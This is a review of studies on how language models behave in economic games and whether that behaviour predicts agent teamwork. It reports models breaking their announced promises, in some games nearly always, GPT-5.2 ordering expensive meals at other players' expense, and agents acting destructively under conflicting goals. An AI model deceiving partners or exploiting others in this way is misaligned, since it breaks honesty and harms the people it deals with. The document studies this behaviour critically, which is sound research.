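Sometimes the models do not play the game that the researchers describe. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) checked their own earlier study of 1,855 games against the raw transcripts. According to the first release, their prisoner's dilemma lasted a random number of rounds between 7 and 15, and the players knew the upper limit. In fact, every game lasted 15 rounds, and the prompt gave the current round number but nothing about when the game would end.

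Whether cooperating was a mistake depends on what the players knew about the game's length. The argument for constant defection works backwards from a last possible round that both players know, and these players did not know of one. Excluding blank answers, the models cooperated about 89 to 95% of the time, which may have been sensible if they expected the game to go on. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the comparison with constant defection.

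The correction does not affect studies that told the models how long the game would last, as Pal and colleagues and Affonso did. A model that cooperated in the final rounds of those games did give up points. Still, whether a model cooperated irrationally depends on what it was told in the prompt, so the length set in the program is not enough to support that claim.

The audit also found that the program had recorded many blank answers as defections. Each answer was limited to 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and some reasoning models used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 decisions recorded for the model Kimi K2, or 78%. Pechon-Elkins and Chun retracted the first release's finding that Kimi K2 showed "strategic defection timing".

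A blank response can also make a model look lenient, as with the false zeros for punishment in Teo's public goods game. Blanks are especially likely to distort comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models, because long reasoning is more likely to exceed a token limit. If blanks count as defections, the reasoning models will look more selfish. Affonso reduced this risk by allowing thinking models 16,384 tokens, four times as many as the other models.

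### Unpaid points, small models and self-play

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) copied the points from a human experiment but not their conversion into money, on the grounds that models need no incentive to play. Models do answer without pay, but that doesn't show that losing points affects their choices as it would a paid player's.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying every payoff by the same constant changed how much models cooperated. The size of the change depended on the model and the language of the prompt. In standard theory, this scaling leaves the best choice unchanged, so the result is a reason to doubt that the games measure a stable disposition.

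Bin Tareaf's twelve models were also all small, and the only reasoning model was an imitation of a larger one, so they may be unusually erratic. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that smaller open models, such as Llama and Qwen, varied more in their decisions than larger ones. As a responder in the ultimatum game, GPT was willing to accept $1 in all 100 runs. But a model that gives the same answer to one prompt 100 times may still answer a reworded prompt differently, as Ye and colleagues found with GPT-5.2.

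Having a model play against itself also hides how it treats opponents who behave differently. In Bin Tareaf's basic prisoner's dilemma, five of the twelve models cooperated in essentially every round against their own copies, so their games don't show whether they would retaliate against a defection or forgive it. Programmed opponents avoid this problem, as do tests that describe a partner's previous move.

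### Evidence for stable differences

Affonso's study of 25 models is the strongest evidence against these doubts. It replaced the names of the moves with neutral letters, chosen at random from six pairs, and separately randomised the order of the options. A preference for the first option or for the word "cooperate" therefore cannot explain why some models cooperated in most rounds and others in almost none. Anthropic's four larger models also cooperated at nearly the same rate as one another.

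Randomizing the order removes its effect from the average but does not make a model's behavior stable. If a model cooperates 85% of the time with one order and 27% with the other, random ordering will reliably give an average of about 56%, which is far from the rate under either order. Affonso also planned to vary the cover story, the goal and the personality in the prompt, but did not run these tests at scale.

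Changes in wording can reverse the ranking of two models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had models play a bluffing game under three descriptions of the same rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time under all three. GPT-4o mini bluffed much less than Claude under the original description (8%) but slightly more under the other two (65 to 67%). Only the original description used the word "bluff", which may have made GPT-4o mini bluff less.

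Similar behavior across different games would also suggest a stable disposition. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compared models with people, and found that the models were consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium. These categories include opposite behaviors, which weakens this evidence for a disposition. In the ultimatum game, a proposer could fit the finding by offering half, which is fairer than what most people offer, or by offering almost nothing, which is closer to the standard equilibrium.

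Affonso found that the differences between developers in cooperation extended to trust, but that more cooperative models did not demand less in bargaining. Models may have several separate tendencies rather than a general kindness or harshness. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) similarly reports that Akata and colleagues found stable levels of both cooperation and spite across repeated games.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, found much less consistency in whether models kept promises. Groups of five agents announced what they would do and then acted, in six games over ten rounds. Depending on the game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke its promises 0 to 62% of the time, GPT-5.2 15 to 97%, and Llama 4 Maverick 10 to 99%.

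But a disposition does not require the same behavior in every game, and breaking a promise can sometimes help the group. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, both GPT-5.2 and Llama broke more than 96% of their promises. GPT-5.2 ordered expensive meals at the others' expense, while Llama announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones. GPT-5.2 broke between 90% and 100% of its promises in every round, so its behavior was stable within that game even though it changed greatly between games.

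Several researchers have checked whether their findings depend on the wording. GPT-4's unforgiving play persisted when Akata and colleagues changed the prompt. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) used several system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a task) and several neutral versions of each request. These checks make the individual findings more credible, but they don't show that the findings hold for other models. If Ye and colleagues had tested only DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, they would have found almost no effect of persona format.

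The results so far support narrow claims better than broad ones. For example, there is good evidence that GPT-4 held a grudge in one game under several wordings, but calling the model vengeful would require similar results in other games and with other kinds of prompt.

### From games to agent tasks

An agent that books travel or negotiates with suppliers will rarely see a table of payoffs. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested whether behavior in games predicts behavior in more realistic work. They had 41 open models play six games, then put copies of each model into teams that analyzed data and wrote a scientific report. The teams shared a budget, so heavy use by one left less for the others. Another language model scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

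In one game, players had to draw on a shared pool to do good work without exhausting it. Models that took more from the pool produced worse reports on all three measures. A model that took one standard deviation more than average scored about 2 points lower for accuracy, 16 for quality and 23 for completeness, on scales of 0 to 100. These estimates adjust for model size and scores on three tests of general ability.

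Results from the other games were less consistent. Models that put more effort into a coordination game wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and lower in quality. In another game, players took from a common resource and could pay one token to remove two from a member of their own group. Models that took more despite this threat wrote reports that were more accurate and complete but lower in quality. Kumar and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that sensitivity to punishment matters, but the accuracy and completeness results suggest that models less restrained by the threat did better.

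The estimates may also be less certain than they look. The study includes thousands of team runs, but each model has only one score per game, so the comparison rests on 41 models. The analysis uses eleven characteristics to explain the differences between models, and the published equation treats repeated runs of the same model as independent. Kumar and colleagues describe the links as associations and do not claim that cooperation in games causes better teamwork.

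They also tried to make the models more cooperative by prompting them to consider what the other players were thinking. This moved play in the games slightly closer to what was best for everyone. In the scientific work, it made the reports about 2 points more complete but did not noticeably improve their accuracy or quality. A prompt that changes behavior in a game may therefore do little in a realistic task.

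Even this study did not test whether punishment carries over. It used how much models took in the game with fines as a predictor, not how much or whom they fined, and did not record retaliation between the teams. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured costly punishment or retaliation by the same models in both games and realistic agent tasks. It is therefore unknown whether a model that pays to punish an unfair dictator would spend its user's money to penalize a dishonest supplier.

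Indirect evidence gives some reason to doubt that the games measure a stable disposition. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gap between what models predict or endorse and what they do. For example, a model may correctly predict that players will take turns but fail to take turns itself, or give acceptable answers to moral dilemmas and then act destructively as an agent with conflicting goals. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed the prisoner's dilemma and public goods game in settings such as business competition, and no model behaved morally in all of them.

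Economists also debate how well economic games reflect people's behavior outside the laboratory, as Niszczota and Antoniou note. Small changes to a game can alter the result. For example, people are less generous in the dictator game when they can also take money from the other player. Researchers can at least compare people's choices in the laboratory with decades of evidence about their behavior elsewhere, but the record for AI agents is short, and new models keep replacing the ones researchers have tested.
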